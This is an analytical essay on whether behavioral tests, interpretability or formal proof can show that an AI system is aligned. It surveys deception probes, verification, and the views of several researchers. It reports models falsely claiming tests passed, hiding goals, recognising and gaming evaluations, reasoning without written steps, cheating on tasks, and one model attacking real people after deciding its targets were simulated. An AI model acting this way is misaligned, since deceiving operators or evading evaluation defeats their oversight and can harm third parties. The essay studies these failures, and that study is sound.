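# Whether demands for mechanistic understanding or proof set a reachable bar for AI alignment

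## What do behavioral tests, mechanistic understanding and proof each show about an AI system?

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Researchers disagree about what evidence could show that a powerful system is aligned. Some think that good behavior on tests can never justify confidence, and that only understanding the system's internal workings or a mathematical proof could. Others think this standard is unreachable or too strict.

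### Why developers have to infer a model's aims

Most software does what a person wrote it to do. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. Amodei's company, Anthropic, and its rivals do not program the behavior of their AI systems in this way.

These systems are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculating units. The connections between units have numerical strengths, called weights, that determine what the network does with an input. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages. In pre-training, the network runs through billions or trillions of examples (for a language model, mostly text whose next word it has to predict), and an algorithm adjusts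 the weights when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalize the ones they don't, which adjusts the weights further. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

The same goes for the model's aims. Suppose that developers reward a model for accurate reports over many thousands of exercises. It might learn to keep its operators well informed, or it might learn to write whatever the graders will approve. As long as the graders catch every false report, these two possible models behave identically in training, and the developers can't simply look up in the weights which one they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for the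 bad case, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises wrongly to new situations.

So developers have to infer a model's aims from evidence. One example is the claim that a model will not deceive its operators, the people who run it and rely on its reports. This is only one part of alignment, but much of the rest depends on it, because people who cannot retrace everything a system did have to rely on its reports.

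### Testing the claim

A behavioral test is any check that uses only a system's inputs and outputs, including any written reasoning it shows. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, examine what a behavioral test of honesty would involve. For example, engineers might tell an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) to run a set of software checks and report whether all of them passed. The log records a failure, and the agent notes it in its written reasoning just before the report, but the report states that everything passed.

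Xiao and colleagues define an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment at the time, in a situation that calls for faithful reporting. Under this definition, a model that cites a nonexistent article that it judges to be real has made an error but has not lied. A model playing a werewolf in the party game Werewolf can also claim to be a villager without showing an honesty bug, because the game permits the claim.

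Without the written reasoning, the same log and report would establish that the report was false, but not whether it was dishonest. Even with the reasoning, judging dishonesty requires assuming that the reasoning reflects the judgment behind the report. Reasoning doesn't always match action: Xiao and colleagues mention a model that attempted to upload data to an outside address while its reasoning described answering without any tools. Their definition is also narrower than the everyday idea of deceit, since it leaves out omissions, hints and misplaced confidence, any of which could mislead an operator.

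The situations that engineers test also differ from the ones that come later. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car drives a million miles and the test driver never has to step in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. A deceptive system might also distinguish tests from real use and behave accordingly.

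### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Sharkey and colleagues describe one main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. They count a network's decision-making as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. Predicting a model's behavior on any input would come close to settling whether it will deceive, but a small improvement in control would not.

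Examining a model's internals can show that its explanation of a correct answer, however plausible, does not match what the network computed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network approximates the sum and another computes the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This is hardly deception, since Claude probably learned to explain sums from people's explanations of them. Researchers can also check such findings by altering the network's internal representations. When they replaced Claude's representation of Texas with that of California, its answer for the capital of the state containing Dallas changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

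An experiment in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the claim about operators. The researchers studied eight versions of one openly available model, each trained further to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it did not have. The same denial could therefore be a lie from one version and true from another, and a reader could not tell which from the text alone. The researchers used a probe, a small classifier applied to the numbers a network computes as it runs, which they had trained on other kinds of falsehood, mostly statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. On one matched pair of models, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones.

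Results over all eight versions were more mixed. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five versions, slightly above 80% for two, and 63% for one. Guessing gives 50%. One version was trained to steer paying business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe caught nearly all of its false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-service role, in a sense does not believe that it has the goal. An operator who ran the check in that setting would still have missed the goal.

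Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to admitting and to denying that it answered untruthfully. Its median score was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. These probabilities often revealed untruthful answers even though the wording of the denials did not. Whether they count as internal or as outputs is partly a matter of definition.

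A probe is a modest form of interpretability because it shows that some signal correlates with lying, but not how the network produces the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that some earlier probes often flagged fiction and role-play, so they may have been detecting something broader than deceit. A probe can also have a high AUROC, which averages detection over all false-alarm rates, and still detect poorly when the false-alarm rate is low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 97.9%, but it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

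Methods that trace a model's computation reveal more about how the model works, but they cover only a small part of that computation. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. Partial coverage is a bigger problem for showing that something is absent than for showing that it is present. Researchers can show that a model contains machinery for deceiving people by finding it once, but to show that it contains none, they would have to account for everything that could serve that purpose.

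### Proving it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. The precise statement is the specification. Neural networks are open to this in principle: *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the point that although no person writes them, they follow an exact sequence of instructions, as programs do. If $f$ is the network, $X$ a set of inputs and $\psi$ a property of outputs, the thing to prove is

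$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x)),$$

that is, the output has the property for every input in the set. A test checks one input. A proof covers the whole region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, and when the property fails, the search for a proof can turn up an input that breaks it.

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. For an image classifier, this means a picture keeps its correct label under every change smaller than some amount $\varepsilon$. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes research on verifying machine learning as largely confined to a narrow class of such properties. "Does not deceive its operators" is different because it refers to what operators believe, and they are outside the network.

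Such a statement can be written down, at least on a small scale. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition in which one agent deceives another about a proposition if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second has a false belief about the proposition, and the first does not share that belief. To make this computable, the paper defines belief by behavior, so that an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false.

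Sahbane and colleagues applied the definition of deception to two games. In one, a player is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and an opponent wants to attack only a weak player. The player's best policy is to defend every time, so that when it is weak the opponent mistakenly believes it is strong. The researchers' program checked every setting of the game and rejected any policy that met the definition in even one of them. The result is certain because the program checked every setting. But the first game has only two settings and the second has six, and the researchers warn that exhaustive checking might become intractable in larger, more realistic problems.

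A proof gives certainty only about a property as it was formally defined. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that a proof checker will reject an incorrect proof but cannot catch a mistake in the specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) likewise observes that standard verification establishes that a program meets its specification, but gives little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant. Even if someone correctly proved that a real model never commits an honesty bug, as Xiao and colleagues define the term, the model could still mislead its operators by leaving things out.

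### How sure, and on what grounds

How confident people must be that the model will not deceive its operators, whether better than even, 99.9% or nearly certain, is a separate question from what kind of evidence they will accept. The two are easy to confuse, and "proof" sounds like the strictest standard for both, but a person can be strict about one and lax about the other.

Imagine an operator who is strict about confidence and relaxed about evidence. She wants to be 99.9% sure that the model lies in fewer than one report in a million, and she will take test results. Suppose that the tested reports are independent of each other and typical of real use, that she would notice any lie, and that she starts with no view about the rate of lying. After $n$ reports without a lie, the probability that the true rate is below $r$ is roughly

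$$1 - e^{-rn}.$$

A million clean reports then give her 63% confidence, which is also about the most that "probably" can mean in the self-driving car example. Three million give 95%, and 6.9 million give 99.9%. A limit on the rate of lying that is ten times stricter requires ten times as many reports for the same confidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) make the general point that moving from everyday reliability to that of aviation takes a massive increase in rigor and evidence. Still, on her assumptions, tests alone are enough to support her conclusion. Someone who rejects it should dispute those assumptions, above all the one that tested reports are typical of real use.

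A person might insist on a proof but be lenient about its assumptions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer such a proof in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their proposed AI system estimates how likely statements are to be true, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a version that would cause harm above a set threshold when it runs behind a safety filter. One assumption, which they argue for but do not prove, is that dangerous versions are very rare among all the possible ones. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or human misuse. If the person who insisted on a proof thinks the assumptions have a 60% chance of holding, the theorem meets that demand but by itself supports only about 60% confidence in its conclusion.

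A formal guarantee can be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof that a system always meets its specification or a sound upper bound on the probability that it fails to. Both hold relative to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, which may be wrong.

Proof or deep understanding may be the only way to reach near certainty about a very capable system, which would link the two scales. But that claim needs its own argument about what tests can show for such systems, because it does not follow from the stakes being high.

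### What "reachable" can mean

Whether anyone can meet a demand for understanding or proof depends on what "can" means, and there are at least three senses in play.

In the weakest sense, the demand is reachable if nothing in mathematics rules out the proof or the explanation. The two small games show that it is possible, in some cases, to check for deception under one definition of it. They don't show whether such a check exists for every system, or for any system worth building.

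A demand may pass that test and still require more work than people could ever do. So a second sense of "reachable" is feasible with enough time and AI help. That help is substantial, though people still have to decide what is worth proving. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and that people don't have to trust the proofs these models suggest, because a checker rejects the bad ones.

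In the third sense, a demand is reachable only if it can be met before anyone builds very powerful systems. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and a method that works perfectly ten years after such systems arrive would be too late. The same demand can therefore be reachable in the first sense but not in the third, and the answers may differ between proof and understanding. Unlike the others, the third sense also depends on developers' choices, because waiting longer before building the most powerful systems gives slow methods more time to succeed.

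## Who asks for understanding or proof, and how strict is the demand?

The published positions of people who call for proof or mechanistic understanding differ a great deal, and they do not share one impossible standard. Some want a theorem, while others mainly want developers to know more than they do now. The most pessimistic people in the debate ask for the lowest level of confidence.

### Proof as the only guarantee

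Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strictest demand. In *Provably Safe Systems*, they argue that the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is to build it so that it provably meets requirements people have set.

Tegmark and Omohundro begin their argument with Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have only finitely many states, they reason that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful enough AGI may find that way, and will exploit it if the AGI or the person controlling it is malicious.

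If a system were safe but nobody had proved it, people would have to decide whether to trust it based on beliefs and evidence, both of which a clever adversary can manipulate. A proof is different because no system, however intelligent, can prove something false, and checking a proof takes little effort.

The argument depends mostly on this last point, about manipulation. The completeness theorem concerns whether a proof exists, and for a finite system that someone has described exactly, a proof exists whenever the property holds (in the worst case, it consists of checking every state). That doesn't show that anyone needs to have the proof. The point about manipulation does show this, but it assumes that the system can interfere with the evidence about itself, which is plausible for a system cleverer than its examiners and much less so for a weak one.

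Tegmark and Omohundro make one of the strictest demands, both in how much confidence they want and in what kind of evidence they accept. They want humanity to have "extremely high confidence of safety", not just to turn out to be safe. They call passing evaluations necessary but not sufficient, and they think anyone who prefers another approach should explain in detail how it guarantees success. They still leave room for probability, since one of the research problems they list is to prove that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits.

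Their demand is also less about alignment than it first appears, because they want proof that certain harmful things can't happen even if the AI aims to cause them. They suggest that people could require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, and a checker could validate the proof whether or not the AI was aligned.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people deploy under this scheme will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They value interpretability largely as a way to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as verifiable code. A company that understood its language model very well but deployed the model itself would usually still not meet their standard. They accept that the scheme could be very expensive, and ask whether human survival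 is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when the world's yearly output is about $105 trillion.

### A number instead of a certainty

Both of them also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with 15 others. It appeared the following year and asks for somewhat less. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that pair an AI system with a specification, a verifier and a mathematical description of the system's effects on the world. Besides proofs and sound bounds on the probability of failure, they accept an estimate of such a bound if it converges as computing resources increase. Such an estimate can be wrong at any given moment, so it falls some way short of a proof.

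They don't say how small the probability of harm must be. They think society should decide that, ideally by collective deliberation, and could express it as a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of a given size. They do say that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear plants or medical devices should meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to show that their systems meet the standards, but only for systems above some threshold of risk or capability.

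They argue that approaches "based only on experimental tests" are insufficient, though the case for a system's safety may use empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both. Testing against deliberate attacks can strengthen that case, as can a mechanistic understanding of the system's parts. For example, if engineers can show that two redundant components each fail at most once in a thousand uses, and that the failures are independent, then both fail together at most once in a million uses.

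Dalrymple and colleagues expect stronger guarantees to require a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. They expect this need to arise at about the level Anthropic calls ASL-3, which covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. The paper isn't entirely consistent about how firm this requirement is. Its conclusion claims only that the approach "may be necessary", and it treats testing, interpretability and formal guarantees as a portfolio. It also allows researchers to reach a guarantee by extracting a readable decision procedure from a trained network and proving properties of that procedure. The paper therefore insists on a well-founded number but is fairly flexible about its size and source.

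The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote that paper, has used stronger language in public. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that to advance safely toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, we must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Taken literally, this is stricter than the paper, since a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm is still capable of it. But the theorem he and his colleagues published in 2026 only limits the chance of harm, under stated assumptions. That work is probably a better guide to what he would accept than one sentence supporting a public appeal.

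The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published the appeal itself in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Neither condition mentions proof or interpretability, and the second concerns who gets to decide rather than evidence about the system.

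A scientific consensus could form around test results, but this would be difficult while many scientists believe that tests can't settle the matter. A broad consensus would need at least some of them to change their minds. The signatories' bar could therefore be about as strict as the standards of the scientists hardest to persuade.

### Less ignorance and more time

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei expected AI systems to become highly autonomous and central to the economy and national security. He called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Taken literally, this is a low bar, and the partial findings his company had already published arguably clear it. But he hoped for more than that. He wanted a kind of brain scan that would probably catch a wide range of problems, for use alongside other methods.

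He also called interpretability "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance helps to diagnose problems and so improves the odds of a good outcome, even if it falls short of a fixed standard. He did not want governments to mandate such scans at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require of companies.

Amodei's writing from 2026 is more about pace. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked companies to take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

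In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can never bring the risks of AI "to precisely zero" but can make them very small. He thinks whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and control of the overall pace. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

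Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for its next model, Amodei explains in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company therefore delayed the start of training by at least six weeks. Amodei would postpone it further if needed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

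So Amodei wants a good deal of confidence and is open to different kinds of evidence for it. But "adequate", "higher" and "very small" are not thresholds that an outsider could use to tell when a company had done enough, so much depends on the judgment of the company and its evaluators.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reads Amodei as holding that competent operations and moderate caution can bring the risks down to an acceptable level. He makes the more basic objection that Amodei mostly asserts this and doesn't argue for it. But he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside their economic and social effects. The two disagree mainly about the more capable systems to come.

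### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, expect superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it any time soon. Yet each has stated a surprisingly low bar for alignment, one that doesn't require mathematical proof.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect disaster. In the preface to the version MIRI now publishes, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. He is not asking for "provable" alignment, for an AI that shares human values exactly, or for absolute certainty that it won't kill everyone. He also says he doesn't care what method is used, provided that people have "justifiable cause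 to believe" that the system will not kill literally everyone.

He also doesn't consider the problem impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice. His example of such an idea is $\max(x, 0)$, a formula that neural networks use to calculate a unit's output. It is simpler than the formula most networks used in the field's first decades and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover and widely adopt it. He expects people to face superintelligence with the equivalent of the old formula, and to have no second chance if they get it wrong.

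Yudkowsky's demand is also strict because the system has to be powerful. It must be able to do something large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, which he calls a pivotal use. A weak system that harms nobody doesn't count. This requirement explains a good deal of his pessimism. A developer could easily meet his bar for confidence with a modest system, but he thinks the next developer's stronger system would still be dangerous.

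In 2022, Soares similarly asked readers why they would believe, with at least 50% confidence, that an AGI they were about to launch would perform a pivotal act and that this would end well. He said he was not looking for proofs, because "that would be crazy". He sorted the possible answers into three sources of justification and doubted all of them.

Even if an AI only writes plans, Soares doubts that people could evaluate one big enough to matter. The plan might include long strands of DNA that supposedly code for a tiny protein factory, and a reader would struggle to confirm that this is all they do. A real plan would also branch. It might call for building a laboratory, running experiments and deciding what to do next based on the results. Nobody can review decisions that the AI hasn't made yet, so approving the plan means trusting the AI's thinking.

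You might instead understand the system's cognition well enough to know how it reached its plan and that it never considered killing people, even if you don't know what it will do. Soares thinks this fails too, at least with current methods, because developers train these minds and understand very little of what goes on in them. He also thinks almost any goal gives an AI reasons to do things people wouldn't want, such as acquiring power. But he considers this the weakest of his three objections.

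The remaining source is heavy precedent, which means the system has done many similar tasks before and its developers have trained out the problems. Soares couldn't think of any pivotal act with a safe equivalent to practice on. And an AI able to carry out such an act could probably tell when the stakes were real, and would have a reason to behave well until then.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had a mixed approach. As Soares understood it, the plan was to build a system's thinking out of short, human-like steps, and to trust each kind of step because people had already watched it work. Soares didn't expect the first AGIs to have a design that suited this plan. He also asked why steps that each look harmless couldn't add up to a plan for killing everyone.

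The argument about precedent depends heavily on Soares's stated assumption that an early AGI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Many others expect a slower transition with no such moment. Soares admitted that he had trouble picturing this and was therefore a poor judge of where confidence could come from in that case. If the transition is gradual, developers may get to practice on tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, which would make precedent a much better source of confidence.

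A low bar for confidence can still rule out a kind of evidence. Suppose that an aligned system always passes a set of tests, and a misaligned one passes with probability $q$. If $p$ is the probability of alignment before the tests, then the probability after a pass is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

If someone starts at 5% and misaligned systems always pass ($q = 1$), the probability is still 5% after any number of passes. To reach 50%, $q$ must be no more than about 5%, so the tests must catch at least roughly 95% of misaligned systems. Someone who starts at 50% meets the same bar before running any tests. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how Soares can ask for even odds and still dismiss an excellent test record, because he starts from a low probability and thinks a capable misaligned system would pass.

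This leaves only understanding, a conclusion that Soares's later essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes more explicit. It argues that, for at least some parts of a system's design, people will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. Soares also doubts that any institution could reliably tell real solutions from fake ones without a mature science of AI. If he is right, that is a problem for Amodei's outside evaluators and for the scientific consensus that the 2025 signatories want, since both need people who can recognize a solution. But Soares also sees a drawback to understanding, because he expects a science of AI to make AI more powerful well before it solves alignment.

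The book that he and Yudkowsky published in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, continues this theme, predicting human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Its chapter on how AI companies approach alignment is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*. Alchemists lacked a theory of what they were mixing, and chemistry supplied one without needing theorems about each experiment. The comparison suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares want a mature science of AI and would not insist on a formal proof.

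### Irresponsible, or doomed?

In August 2019, a researcher on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing alignment research, tried to clarify the belief, which seemed common there, that we need "proof-level guarantees", or something close to them, before building powerful AI. The researcher said this could be a normative claim that building powerful AI without such guarantees would be irresponsible, given how bad extinction would be. It could also be an empirical claim that catastrophe is nearly inevitable if people run a powerful AI without something like a proof that it will be beneficial.

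A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone who thinks an unproven system has a 95% chance of turning out fine rejects the empirical claim, but may still find a 5% chance of extinction outrageous.

The researcher was unsure about the normative claim but rejected the empirical one, because he or she expected smaller failures with the same underlying cause to come first, and people to notice, understand and fix them. Another participant saw no reason to expect every failure of a very capable system to show up first in weaker ones. For example, an AI might pursue a stand-in for what people want, and this might work well until the AI becomes capable enough to exploit the difference between the two.

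The researcher then conceded that the argument about early warnings would not satisfy anyone who wanted more than 99% confidence. So the two disagreed partly about how sure people need to be, and they could have reached different decisions even if they had agreed about the evidence.

The participant who defended proof wanted a small set of assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together would rule out catastrophic failure, with proofs of supporting claims such as limits on certain kinds of error. This participant did not expect anyone to prove that "this AI will be beneficial". Someone else was strict about the level of confidence but less so about the kind of evidence. This person wanted extremely high justified confidence in any AI likely to come into wide use and thought it probably unattainable, but did not want to rule out ways of reaching it other than proof.

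One participant searched for a clear statement of the empirical claim about proof and found nothing closer than a remark Yudkowsky made in 2012 about AI systems that modify themselves. He wrote that a proof that the modifications are stable would not guarantee safety, but that with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". This remark may be one origin of the idea that he demands proof, but it concerns a much narrower property than being beneficial, and the preface to *AGI Ruin* does not demand proof.

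### Who holds the strict bar

Of these people, only Tegmark and Omohundro come close to demanding both near certainty and proof. They hold both versions of the claim: that people should not rely on unproven systems (the normative version), and that hostile AGIs would very likely find the flaws in such systems. As co-authors of the later paper, they endorsed a more flexible standard. Dalrymple and colleagues hold mainly the normative version, with "quantitative guarantee" in place of "proof".

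Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of the empirical claim that concerns understanding rather than proof. They believe disaster is close to certain unless we understand far better how AI works. Their strictness about evidence comes mostly from their beliefs about powerful AI rather than from the level of confidence they require.

This affects which objections work against whom. The objection that no engineer ever achieves certainty partly works against the strongest statements of Tegmark and Omohundro. It fails against Yudkowsky, because he would accept worse odds than any regulator would allow. To show that he is wrong to dismiss tests, a critic has to argue that good behavior in tests can raise the odds of survival to 50% for a system powerful enough to tell when a test is over.

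## Why might passing behavioral tests not be enough?

Critics of behavioral testing have in mind an AI system that wants something its developers don't. Suppose it understands that they will retrain it if it misbehaves in a test and release it if it behaves well. It will probably get more of what it wants, almost whatever that is, if they release it unchanged. If it can also distinguish tests from deployment, and is capable enough to imitate an aligned system, it will pass. An aligned system would pass too, so the developers can't tell from a pass which kind of system they have.

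Yudkowsky argues in item 31 of *AGI Ruin* (MIRI's version) that an AI that understands its strategic situation can choose its outputs to deceive people. So "you can't rely on behavioral inspection to determine facts about an AI" that it might want to deceive you about, including how smart it is. Tests can still reveal things the AI has no reason to hide, and "can't rely on" doesn't mean that tests provide no evidence about the rest. Amodei compares looking for deceit by interacting with a model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which is "not necessarily useless" but obviously unreliable.

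A patient system could pass tests without even recognizing them. It could behave well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested, and pursue its own aims only when it sees something that testers could not have faked. Such a system would be harmless for as long as it waited, so this possibility matters mainly for systems that might one day be able to defeat their creators.

Yudkowsky also has a version of the worry that doesn't involve deceit. Developers can train and test a system only in conditions where its mistakes aren't lethal, so its good behavior has to carry over to dangerous conditions that nobody has tried, where it could fail without having planned to. More realistic tests would help with that kind of failure, but they help much less against a system that is trying to pass. The claim that tests can never be enough therefore depends mostly on the possibility of deception.

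### How much a pass is worth

The calculation that explained Soares's low opinion of tests applies here too. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If $q$ is again the probability that a misaligned model passes, $m$ is the probability of hidden misalignment before the tests, and aligned models always pass, then the probability of misalignment after a pass is

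$$\frac{mq}{mq + (1-m)}.$$

If the developer initially puts the probability of misalignment at 10% and misaligned models pass 30% of the time, a pass lowers that probability to $0.03/0.93$, or about 3.2%. Passing a second, independent set of tests of the same quality would lower it to about 1%. If misaligned models pass 99% of the time, the result after one pass is $0.099/0.999$, or 9.9%, so the developer has learned almost nothing, although the test record looks the same. People who disagree about the value of a clean record therefore mostly disagree about $q$, the rate at which misaligned models pass, which the record doesn't reveal.

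The 99% has to apply to the whole set of tests. If a misaligned model had a 1% chance of slipping up on each test, independently of the others, a hundred tests would catch it 63% of the time, and passing them all would reduce the developer's 10% to about 4%. Passing five hundred would reduce it to less than 0.1%. But the slips probably aren't independent. If something about the setting, such as implausibly tidy files, lets the model recognize one test, it may well let the model recognize all the other tests by the same people.

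Aligned models may also sometimes fail behavioral tests, through clumsiness or confusion. If they pass 90% of the time and deceptive models pass 99%, a pass raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to 10.9%.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Needham and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025, when they showed that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records that resemble ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

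The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests many models before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four leading models act as coding assistants inside a simulated AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage. But a model that believes the lab is simulated has a reason to behave well that it wouldn't have in a real one.

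AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than the team had expected. According to a Chinese news report on this research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The news report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

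The 96% figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. Considering a possibility isn't the same as concluding that it is true. More importantly, a model that had the same suspicion in 96% of its ordinary jobs couldn't use it to tell the two apart, and might behave well everywhere just in case. The argument against tests depends on a difference between how often a model suspects a test during tests and how often it does so during real use, and the 96% measures only the first.

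Models can also make the opposite mistake and take reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

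They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model reasons that nothing around it is real. This makes failures more informative than passes. A model may behave well only because it suspects it is in a test, but an attack made under that suspicion still counts as evidence of a failure, because the same reasoning can lead to an attack on real people.

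Testers can't count on models to keep saying when they suspect they're being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, expects more capable models to be better at concealing these suspicions. Models also need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

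### Does suspicion change what models do?

A model could know that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, in which case its awareness would not make the test less reliable. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency "evaluation invariance", and Anthropic encourages it in its models.

Anthropic has some evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In the company's automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, the score meant that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema complains, Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Awareness that makes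 a model slightly more polite and awareness that stops it from committing fraud would count equally toward the 43%.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which telling a model it was being tested changed its behavior. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

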